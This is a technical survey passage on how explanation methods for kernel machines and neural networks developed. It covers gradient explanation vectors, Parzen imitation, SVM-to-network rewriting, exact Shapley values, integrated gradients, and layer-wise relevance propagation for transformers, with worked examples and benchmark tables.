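$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x^{(i)}) \, \big(x_j - x_j^{(i)}\big)$$

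Moving towards a training point raises $f$ if the point's coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. The effect of each point is zero at the point itself, strongest at a distance of $\sigma$, and negligible far away. Each coefficient belongs to a training point rather than a feature and is the same for every input. The similarities change with the input, and the differences $x_j - x_j^{(i)}$ change with both the input and the feature, so each feature gets a different score at each input.

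The factor $\varphi(u)$ makes explanation vectors shorter when the model is more certain. It is about 0.40 at $u = 0$, where the probability is 0.5, and about 90 times smaller at $u = 3$, where the probability is 0.999. It multiplies every entry equally, so it does not change the order of the features within one explanation. But comparing the sizes of entries between two inputs can mislead, because a vector can be short just because the prediction is confident.

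### Classifiers without probabilities

A support vector machine outputs a score, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier outputs only a label. Taking the gradient of the support vector machine's score is risky because, with a Gaussian kernel, the score flattens away from the training points. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, each forming a cluster on a line. Beyond the outer edge of each cluster, the slope of the score has the wrong sign.

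Their solution is to imitate the classifier with a model that does have probabilities:

1. Let the classifier label a set of points. It can label as many as necessary, so there is no shortage of training data for the imitation.
2. Estimate the probability of class $c$ at $x$ as the share of the total similarity that comes from points labelled $c$. This is a Parzen window estimate, and a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ measures the similarity.
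3. Choose the width $\sigma$ for which the imitation and the classifier disagree on the fewest test points.
4. Differentiate the imitation.

The resulting formula is long, but it simplifies to

$$\hat{\zeta}(x) = \frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{own}}\big)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of the assigned class. $m_{\text{own}}$ is the average of the points with the same label as $x$, weighted by their similarity to $x$, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the same average for the remaining points. The explanation is therefore the difference between the typical nearby example of another class and the typical nearby example of the input's own class.

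Baehrens and colleagues applied this to their nearest-neighbour classifier for *Iris versicolor*. The imitation fitted best at a width of 0.26, with an error of 3%. Petal length and width together mattered more than the sepals. The other two species share the label "not *versicolor*", but for opposite reasons, since *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. An average over all the flowers with that label would mix these reasons.

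The second test used handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels. A support vector machine trained on 47 twos and 53 eights made no training errors and misclassified 5% of the 100 test digits. The imitation classified 2% of the test digits differently from the original. For a typical two, the explanation vector highlighted the strokes it would need to become an eight. Baehrens and colleagues then changed the images step by step along the vector. Many twos turned into eights, but some eights never became twos. One "two" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and its explanation showed which parts to add and remove. The explanations were less pronounced on the test digits than on the training digits.

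The imitation copies only the classifier's labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get exactly the same explanation, even if they compute their scores differently. The explanation also depends on the width. In another example, a small width matched a support vector machine most closely but gave zero vectors inside each class. A larger width gave useful directions there, and a very large one left only two directions, some of them wrong.

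### Toxic substructures and the exception of steroids

Baehrens and colleagues ran their largest experiment on mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA. Drug developers want to avoid it, and the standard laboratory check is the Ames test. The data contained Ames results for 6,512 compounds, with 2,000 used for training and 4,512 for testing. Each compound was represented by counts of 142 molecular substructures.

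A Gaussian process classifier reached an area under the curve of 84%, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen mutagenic compound higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 84% of the time. Baehrens and colleagues computed an explanation vector for each of the 4,512 test compounds and compared the results with published lists of toxicophores, substructures known to cause mutations, and detoxicophores, which counteract them.

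They then asked whether one could have found these lists from the explanations alone. They ranked all 142 features by their mean gradient over the test set. Nine of the ten known toxicophores were near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible value of 140. The results held on ten other random splits of the data.

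The mean gradient worked well here because most of these substructures push the prediction in the same direction in most compounds. Steroids, a family of molecules that includes many hormones, were an exception. Epoxide, a ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, is a known toxicophore, and its gradient was positive in almost all non-steroids that contained it. In almost all steroids that contained it, the gradient was just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, but nobody had given the model that rule. The average ranking would therefore have misled a chemist about the epoxide in a steroid, whereas the individual explanations were correct.

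The same comparison suggested that aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxicophore, is also less harmful in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this effect in the pharmaceutical literature. This finding is weaker because the gradients were less clear and there was no established chemistry to check them against.

The features in this experiment were counts, so a gradient describes a change that is chemically impossible, such as adding a hundredth of an epoxide group. The gradient predicts the effect of adding a whole group only if the model's output keeps moving in the same direction throughout that change.

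### Where the gradient misleads

The gradient can be zero at the centre of a cluster. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the classification, but the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at its centre, so the explanation vector there is zero and doesn't identify the horizontal coordinate as the one that matters.

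Their remedy is to use the second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the probability of the other class grows fastest. In the example, this direction is horizontal. The direction has no sign, which is appropriate because the class changes whether one moves left or right. If the probability is flat around the input, the second derivatives are also zero. A wider Parzen window can then help for points that are not too far from a class boundary.

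Far from the training data, the gradient can point the wrong way. A Gaussian process classifier returns to a probability of 0.5 where it has no data. Suppose an input lies at the edge of the data, where the predicted probability of the positive class is near 0. Moving away from the data raises that probability towards 0.5, so the explanation vector points into empty space instead of towards the positive examples. Baehrens and colleagues reply that such vectors are very short and that the largest absolute values still identify the most influential features. Their reply supports the ranking of the features but not their signs, which a chemist would need in order to know how to change a compound.

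Outliers cause a similar problem. A single mislabelled point distorts the model around it, and distorts the gradient even more than the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues propose averaging the gradients in a small box around the input, which smooths out the distortion if the box is large enough. In all these cases, the gradient correctly describes the model. When the researchers fitted a linear kernel to the triangle data, both the model and its explanations missed the triangle's shape.

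### Examples, reliability and charts

The output of a kernel machine is a sum over training points, so a prediction can also be explained exactly, by the amount $\alpha_i k(x, x^{(i)})$ that each training point $i$ adds to it. Hansen, Baehrens and colleagues (2011), in *Visual Interpretation of Kernel-Based Prediction Models*, show the user the training compounds that contribute most to a prediction. They tested the method in a questionnaire study with 71 participants, using a Gaussian process model of Ames mutagenicity. The participants became significantly better at telling the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The study measured whether explanations help people, which agreement with known chemistry cannot show. The user still has to work out which substructures the displayed compounds share with the new one.

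Montavon, Braun and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing local structure in kernel-based learning*, review techniques for explaining individual predictions and tools for judging how far to trust them. One tool, relevant dimension estimation, assesses how complex and how noisy a learning problem is. They also use it to derive a measure of how reliable each prediction is.

Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, looked for one chart that would serve every input. They count a support vector machine as explainable if its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features:

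$$f(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_{p} f_p(x_p) + \sum_{p \neq q} f_{pq}(x_p, x_q) + \Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$ contains every term that involves three or more features. It is zero for linear kernels and for polynomial kernels of degree two. For a Gaussian kernel with more than two features, it is an error that may or may not be small. Van Belle and colleagues found that when several settings predict equally well, those with a wider kernel are more likely to be explainable. If $\Delta$ is negligible, a doctor can look up a patient's values on coloured bars and add the points. The doctor uses the same chart for all patients and reads each patient's individual contributions from it. The switch example fits this form exactly, because $f = x_2 + g x_1 - g x_2$ has no term with more than two features.

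### A support vector machine rewritten as a network

Charts of this kind do not work for strongly non-linear machines, in which many features interact. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for these machines that extends earlier work on rewriting anomaly detectors and clustering models as neural networks. The paper starts from a defect that Baehrens and colleagues had noticed. The score of a Gaussian support vector machine has peaks and troughs near the training points, so its gradient often does not point towards the class boundary.

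The score is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in C_+} \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_i \rVert^2} - \sum_{j \in C_-} \alpha_j e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2} + \theta$$

where $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the positive and negative support vectors $u$, all coefficients $\alpha$ are positive, and $\gamma$ equals $1/(2\sigma^2)$. Leave out the offset $\theta$ for the moment, and call the first sum $S_+$ and the second $S_-$. The machine predicts "positive" exactly when $S_+ > S_-$, which is the same condition as $\log S_+ > \log S_-$. One can therefore replace the score by

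$$G(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{S_+}{S_-}$$

without changing a single decision. Bley and colleagues write this function as a network with three layers:

1. The first layer has one neuron for each pair of a positive support vector $u_i$ and a negative one $u_j$. It computes how much closer $x$ is to the positive one, as a difference of squared distances. The squares of $x$ cancel in this difference, which leaves a linear function, $z_{ij} = (x - m_{ij})^\top w_{ij} + b_{ij}$. Its weights are $w_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)$, $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint of the pair, and $b_{ij} = \gamma^{-1}\log(\alpha_i/\alpha_j)$ corrects for unequal coefficients.
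2. The second layer takes a smooth maximum over the positive support vectors, $h_j = \gamma^{-1}\log\sum_i e^{\gamma z_{ij}}$. This value is high if at least one positive support vector is much closer to $x$ than $u_j$ is.
3. The third layer takes a smooth minimum over the negative support vectors. The output is positive exactly when the positive support vectors together outweigh the negative ones, so several weak positive ones can outweigh a single strong negative one.

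The offset becomes one more constant neuron, on the positive or negative side depending on its sign. The network needs no training because all its weights come from the original machine.

Suppose a machine has a positive support vector at $(1, 0)$ and a negative one at $(-1, 0)$, with both coefficients and $\gamma$ equal to 1 and no offset. The class boundary is the line $x_1 = 0$. At the input $(3, 1)$ the score is 0.0067, so the prediction is positive. The slope of the score in $x_1$ is −0.027, which suggests that reducing $x_1$ would make the input more clearly positive, even though it would bring the input closer to the boundary. The network has a single neuron in its first layer and outputs $G(x) = 4x_1$. Its slope in $x_1$ is 4 everywhere, so at $(3, 1)$ the output increases as the input moves away from the boundary.

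The same construction works for nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose output jumps between labels and has no useful gradient. With $k = 5$ neighbours, an input is classified as positive exactly when its third-nearest positive example is closer than its third-nearest negative example. Bley and colleagues therefore replace the smooth maximum and minimum with operations that pick the third-largest and third-smallest values.

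The second half of the method distributes the output over the features by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers. In the two upper layers, each pair $(i, j)$ receives the share $p_i p_j G(x)$. The weights $p_i$ add up to 1 over the positive support vectors and the weights $p_j$ over the negative ones, and support vectors close to $x$ get the most. In the first layer, each pair passes its share on to the features through its linear function:

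$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(x) = \sum_{i \in C_+} \sum_{j \in C_-} p_i p_j \, (x - \eta\, m_{ij}) \odot w_{ij}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, moves the reference from the origin to the midpoint of each pair. At $\eta = 1$ the contribution of one feature becomes

$$\sum_{j \in C_-} p_j \,(x - u_j)^2 - \sum_{i \in C_+} p_i \,(x - u_i)^2$$

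with $x$, $u_i$ and $u_j$ standing for the values of that feature alone. A feature thus supports the positive class if, in that feature, the input is further from the relevant negative examples than from the relevant positive ones. The method treats the weights $p_i$ and $p_j$ as constant near the input, an approximation that is most accurate when one pair dominates.

The double sum splits into two separate sums, as the last formula shows for $\eta = 1$. This avoids adding up all pairs directly, which would be slow because 1,000 support vectors on each side make a million pairs. Bley and colleagues estimate the total computation at about two evaluations of the original classifier. By comparison, removing each pixel in turn from a 784-pixel image takes 784 evaluations.

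### Results of the removal tests

Bley and colleagues compared their method with others on 11 classification tasks, from wine quality to chest X-rays. Their test removed features in sequence and replaced them with values drawn to be consistent with the remaining ones. It recorded +1 while the predicted class stayed the same and −1 once it changed. A lower average over the whole sequence means the explanation ranked the decisive features nearer the top.

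The other methods were the gradient multiplied by the input, the squared gradient, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference to the input), occlusion (which sets one feature at a time to its mean), and Shapley values estimated by sampling. For support vector machines, the new method came first on six tasks and second on two. The table gives a selection, and its last column shows the largest standard deviation among the methods for each task.

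| Task | $\gamma$ | Best other method | New method | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 3 | 0.185 (occlusion) | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 0.494 (occlusion) | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.326 (Shapley) | 0.277 | 0.020 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.01 | 0.505 (four methods) | 0.503 | 0.036 |
| Car evaluation | 3 | 0.023 (Shapley) | 0.058 | 0.021 |
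| Rice varieties | 1 | 0.647 (squared gradient) | 0.696 | 0.016 |

The new method's first place on the breast cancer records means little, because the machine there is almost linear and nearly all methods tie. Its clearest gains are on images and strongly non-linear machines. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, where gradients are unavailable, it ranked first on nine of the 11 tasks, often by a wide margin. On the chest X-rays it scored 0.189, against 0.850 for sampled Shapley values.

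The squared gradient, which is closest to the older sensitivity methods, came last on nine of the 11 tasks for support vector machines. This is partly because it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a feature that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. Removing an opposing feature makes the predicted class less likely to change.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The Shapley estimates used only 10 random removal sequences and integrated gradients only 10 steps, so both could improve with more computation. Bley and colleagues also chose their rules for setting $\eta$ and the other parameters by running the same removal test on 130 artificial data sets, though they did not tune on the 11 tasks themselves. In a further experiment, switching from the gradient of $f$ to the gradient of $G$, with no other change, improved the score on every task, which supports their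 account of why the method works.

They also used the method to study white wines. A nearly linear support vector machine gave nearly straight-line relations between each chemical property and quality. A more flexible one suggested that a moderate amount of sugar is best in wines low in chloride, but that more sugar always lowers the rating of wines high in chloride. An average importance score for sugar would show neither pattern. The two machines gave different explanations for the same wines, so any conclusion about taste depends on which model one trusts.

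In chemistry, researchers similarly explained predictions of how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule. The predictions came from kernel ridge regression, whose output has the same form as a support vector machine's score. With one numerical description of the molecules, the model relied on long distances between atoms, and with another it relied on short distances between heavier atoms. Oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule came out as important with both descriptions.

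### Exact Shapley values for product kernels

Computing a Shapley value takes an output for every subset of the features, and 50 features have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Most software therefore samples some of them. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, show that for many kernel machines no sampling is necessary. A product kernel is a product of one factor per feature. The Gaussian kernel is one, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. To remove a feature, Mohammadi and colleagues set its factor to 1. With only the features in $S$ present, the output is

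$$v(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \prod_{j \in S} k_j\big(x_j, x_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Adding feature $j$ multiplies the term of each training point by $k_j$, so the term changes by $(k_j - 1)$ times its previous value. The weight of a subset in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. The calculation therefore requires only the sum of the products over all subsets of each size, for each training point, and one can build up these sums one feature at a time. The computation needed to explain one prediction grows with $d^2 n$ rather than $2^d$.

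Sampling can be very inaccurate by comparison. With 10 features and 200 sampled subsets, the relative errors summed to about 0.005 across all features. With 50 features, 200 subsets gave a sum above 9, and getting it close to 0.05 took 100,000 subsets.

Even the exact method becomes slow for thousands of features. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replace the sum over subsets with an integral. For one training point, feature $j$ receives

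$$\phi_j = (k_j - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{l \neq j} (1 - t + t\,k_l)\, dt$$

A weighted sum over a few values of $t$ approximates the integral, and the method computes in advance how many values guarantee a chosen accuracy. With 1,000 features, the method took 0.055 seconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, compared with 79.4 seconds for the 2025 method. With 2,000 or more features, the 2025 method did not finish within the 300-second limit.

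"Exact" here refers to the arithmetic, not the choice of reference. Setting a Gaussian factor to 1 assumes that the input matches *every* training point in that feature, which is impossible unless all training points share the same value. For a support vector machine, the signed coefficients add up to zero, so the output without any features is the offset, and the contributions account for the difference between the score and the offset. *QuadraSHAP* also allows a more realistic reference, which fills in absent features with values from real data. The amount of computation then grows with the number of data points used.

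The machine with support vectors at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ is small enough to compare three of these methods by hand at the input $(3, 1)$:

| Method | What it explains | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the score $f$ | −0.027 | −0.013 |
| Network with LRP | log-ratio $G = 12$ | 12 | 0 |
| Shapley value, absent factors set to 1 | score $f = 0.0067$ | 0.0125 | −0.0058 |

All three methods rank $x_1$ first, but they disagree about its sign and about whether $x_2$ matters. Both support vectors have $x_2 = 0$, so moving $x_2$ away from zero reduces both similarities by the same factor. This brings the score closer to zero without changing its sign. The correct contribution of $x_2$ is zero if the question is why the machine predicted the positive class, but negative if the question is why the score is so low.

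## How neural networks came to be explained

Explanations of neural networks changed in the same way as those of kernel machines, from one score per feature for the whole data set to separate feature scores for each data point. In the early 1990s, researchers mostly wanted to know which weights or input features they could remove from a trained network without reducing its accuracy.

### Pruning and averaged sensitivity

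LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed weights to make networks smaller and improve their predictions on new data. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would be slow, so they estimated the effect. At the end of training, the error $E$ is close to a minimum and its first derivatives are close to zero. If we also ignore interactions between weights, setting the weight $w_k$ to zero raises the error by about

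$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w_k^2}\, w_k^2$$

They called $s_k$ the saliency of the weight. The procedure deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network and repeats. If it deletes all of an input's first-layer weights, the network no longer uses that input, so pruning can also select features. But $E$ is the error over the whole training set, so a weight's saliency does not describe any single prediction.

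Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied the idea to inputs instead of weights in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. Their networks classified brain scans, and the map showed the estimated change in error if each input were removed.

Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete (1994) used sensitivity instead of error. They calculated the derivative of the output with respect to each feature for every training example, then summarised the values by their root mean square, mean absolute value or maximum. In the switch example, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1 for 10% of inputs and 0 for the rest. Its mean absolute value is 0.1, against 0.9 for $x_1$, but both have a maximum of 1. Selecting features by their maximum would therefore keep $x_2$, which matters for only a few inputs, without identifying those inputs.

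Baehrens and colleagues wrote that the neural-network literature took only the ensemble view. That fairly describes what these papers reported, but averaging sensitivities requires first computing a gradient for every example, and some researchers did look at those gradients. A 2003 review of methods used in ecology, by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, includes one that plots the derivative for each observation before summing the squares, though the aim was still to understand the data set as a whole.

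### Gradient maps of single images

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain one image at a time. They took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and displayed its absolute value as a picture, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels. This is close to an explanation vector, except that it uses the gradient of a score instead of a probability and drops the sign. They also called the result a saliency map, so the term now covers both an average over a data set and an explanation of one image.

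Gradients are cheap to compute in a neural network. The chain rule gives the derivatives for one layer from those of the next:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g'(z_j)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $j$ runs over the neurons of the next layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum that neuron $j$ passes through $g$. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels.

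The drawback is noise. Samek and colleagues describe a "shattered gradient" effect: the gradient of a deep network locally resembles white noise, and in networks of rectifiers the number of places where it jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. A simple function illustrates why:

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $T$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying $T$ ten times gives a ten-layer network whose output still lies between 0 and 1, but whose slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024 on pieces about 0.001 wide. The gradient is correct at almost every point, but its sign is useless for predicting the effect of changing $x$ by more than the width of a piece. Trained networks are not necessarily this extreme.

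SmoothGrad, one remedy, averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input. It requires a backward pass for each copy and a choice of perturbation size.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero because the output has levelled off. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because $x$ is at least 1.

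Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference $\tilde{x}$ to the input $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature moved:

$$R_i(x) = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t\,(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt$$

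In the flat example with reference 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole output.

The contributions always add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, a property called completeness. This is because the expressions inside the integral, each multiplied by its distance $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, a sum over a limited number of points replaces the integral, so the total is approximate. Each point requires one gradient calculation.

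Completeness holds for every reference, so it can't help to choose one. Take the switch example at $g = 0$, $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = -2$, where the output is −2:

| Reference $(g, x_1, x_2)$ | $g$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | −1.75 | 0.75 | −1 | −2 |

With the second reference, $x_1$ receives a positive contribution even though it has no effect when $g$ is 0. The path starts at $g = 1$ and passes through values such as $g = 0.5$, where both features affect the output. A real switch is never between 0 and 1, so part of the explanation comes from inputs that cannot occur.

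### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, two years before integrated gradients, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP explains the level of the output, and Bley and colleagues later applied it to kernel machines.

LRP starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it. Bach and colleagues call the share it passes to neuron $i$ a message, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, and impose two conditions:

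$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The first condition means that a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it has, and the second means that its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. Together they keep the total relevance equal to $f(x)$ in every layer down to the inputs. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

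Conservation fixes the sum of the relevances but not their individual values. Suppose $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ and the input is $(5, 2)$, so the output is 3. Relevances of 5 and −2 add up to 3, but so do 2.14 and 0.86, which divide the output in proportion to the absolute values 5 and 2. The second division suggests that $x_2$ raised the output, although $x_2$ lowered it. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that a conserving rule can still be meaningless. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

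Their basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed on the way forward. With $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, the message is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The function $g$ does not appear in this formula, so the rule needs no derivatives. Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to kernel classifiers that summarise an image by its small patches, including the Fisher vector type that relied on the text tags in horse pictures. In one test, they trained such a classifier to detect polygons in image tiles that could also contain circles. The training labels did not give the shapes' positions, yet pixels near polygons received positive relevance and pixels near circles received negative relevance. Plausible pictures like this are weaker evidence than a removal test.

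### A network worked by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, both hidden neurons have the value 3, so the output is $6 - 3 = 3$. The basic rule passes it back as follows:

1. The output neuron passes 6 to $h_1$ and −3 to $h_2$, which are the amounts they contributed.
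2. $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$. It divides its relevance of 6 in the same ratio and passes 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$.
3. $h_2$ received 4 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. It passes $-3 \times 4/3 = -4$ to $x_1$ and $-3 \times (-1/3) = 1$ to $x_2$.

The relevance of $x_1$ is $4 - 4 = 0$ and that of $x_2$ is $2 + 1 = 3$.

At $(1, 3)$, $h_1$ is 4 and $h_2$ is inactive, so the output is 8. $h_1$ receives all the relevance and passes it to the inputs in the ratio 1 to 3, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 6. $x_1$ receives none of the relevance in one prediction and a quarter of it in the other, although the weights are the same.

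The zero at $(2, 1)$ comes from two effects that cancel. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the output still depends on $x_1$.

The relevances in this example equal the gradient multiplied by the input. The gradient is $(0, 3)$ at the first input and $(2, 2)$ at the second, which gives $(0, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$. The equality holds for any network of rectifiers under the basic rule, as long as no denominator is zero. The relevance of a neuron can be written as its value times a factor, $R_j = x_j c_j$. For an active neuron $x_j = z_j$, so the denominator cancels and $R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$. The factors start at 1 and follow the same recursion as the gradient, so they equal the gradient. In a deep network, relevances computed with the basic rule therefore contain the gradient's noise, even though the rule conserves relevance exactly.

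### What later rules change

When $z_j$ is close to zero, the basic rule can produce very large messages of opposite sign. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, or subtracting it if $z_j$ is negative. This term absorbs some relevance, as biases do, so the relevances of the inputs no longer sum to exactly $f(x)$. With the large value $\varepsilon = 1$, the relevances at $(2, 1)$ would be 0 and 1.69 instead of 0 and 3.

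The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, relevance is passed back only through positive contributions. At $(2, 1)$, all the relevance then goes through $h_1$, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 1. The basic rule gives the same total but ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. The γ-rule is a compromise that keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones.

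Bach and colleagues also describe a Taylor expansion, the linear approximation behind the concrete example. It uses the slopes at a nearby root point $\tilde{x}$, where the output is zero:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

For the small network, the nearest root to $(2, 1)$ is $(2, 0)$, and the nearest root to $(1, 3)$ is $(-1, 1)$. The expansion is exact for both inputs if we use the slope on the input's side. The expansion agrees with the basic rule at the first input and divides the output equally at the second.

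| Method | $x_1$, $x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ at $(1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Basic LRP, or integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ | 0, 3 | 2, 6 |
| αβ-rule with positive contributions only | 2, 1 | 2, 6 |
| Taylor expansion at the nearest root | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

A suitable root, like other references for deep networks, is hard to find. A search along the line to an image of another class usually ends at an unrealistic image. Deep Taylor decomposition, published in 2017, avoids this search by expanding each operation in the network separately. For an operation with output $f_j$, a linear approximation at some reference point has slopes $J_{ji}$ and a constant remainder. Input $i$ receives the share $J_{ji}\, x_i / f_j(x)$ of the relevance, and the rest goes to the remainder. LRP therefore needs no reference image, but someone still has to choose a reference for each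 kind of operation, and the resulting rules depend on that choice.

### Attention, softmax and normalisation

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains operations that the older rules did not handle well. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its attention layers, each token gathers information from the others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token and collects them as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then calculates

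$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each row of the output $O$ is an average of the values with those weights.

An attention weight works like $g$ in the switch example, because it determines which value reaches the output. A rule must divide the relevance between the weight and the value. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. In the switch example at $g = 0$, this approach, known as CP-LRP, would give the whole output of −2 to $x_2$ and nothing to the switch.

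*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. In the switch example, $x_2$ and its weight $1 - g$ would receive −1 each. The split follows from a Taylor expansion. For a product $ab$, each factor's slope times its value is $ab$, so the two terms sum to $2ab$ and leave a remainder of $-ab$. Dividing the remainder equally gives each factor $ab/2$. Shapley values with a reference of zero give the same result.

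The share that reaches the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues use

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a score before the softmax and $s_i$ the weight after it. This rule gives up strict conservation. A softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ for each even when all the scores are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that a hidden constant should absorb this part of the relevance. Earlier rules enforced conservation here, and most of them could become numerically unstable.

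Normalisation layers divide a token's numbers by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the inputs by the same factor leaves the output almost unchanged. An expansion at the actual input therefore assigns practically all the relevance to the constant term and almost none to the inputs. To avoid this, Ali and colleagues treated the standard deviation as fixed, which passes relevance through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues kept this rule and derived it from an expansion around zero.

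### How the transformer rules compare

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods using removal tests on an image transformer and on LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed the most relevant inputs first, then repeated the test with the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. For Mixtral, another language model, they instead counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question.

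| Method | Photographs | Film reviews (LLaMa 2) | Next word (LLaMa 2) | Answers (Mixtral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

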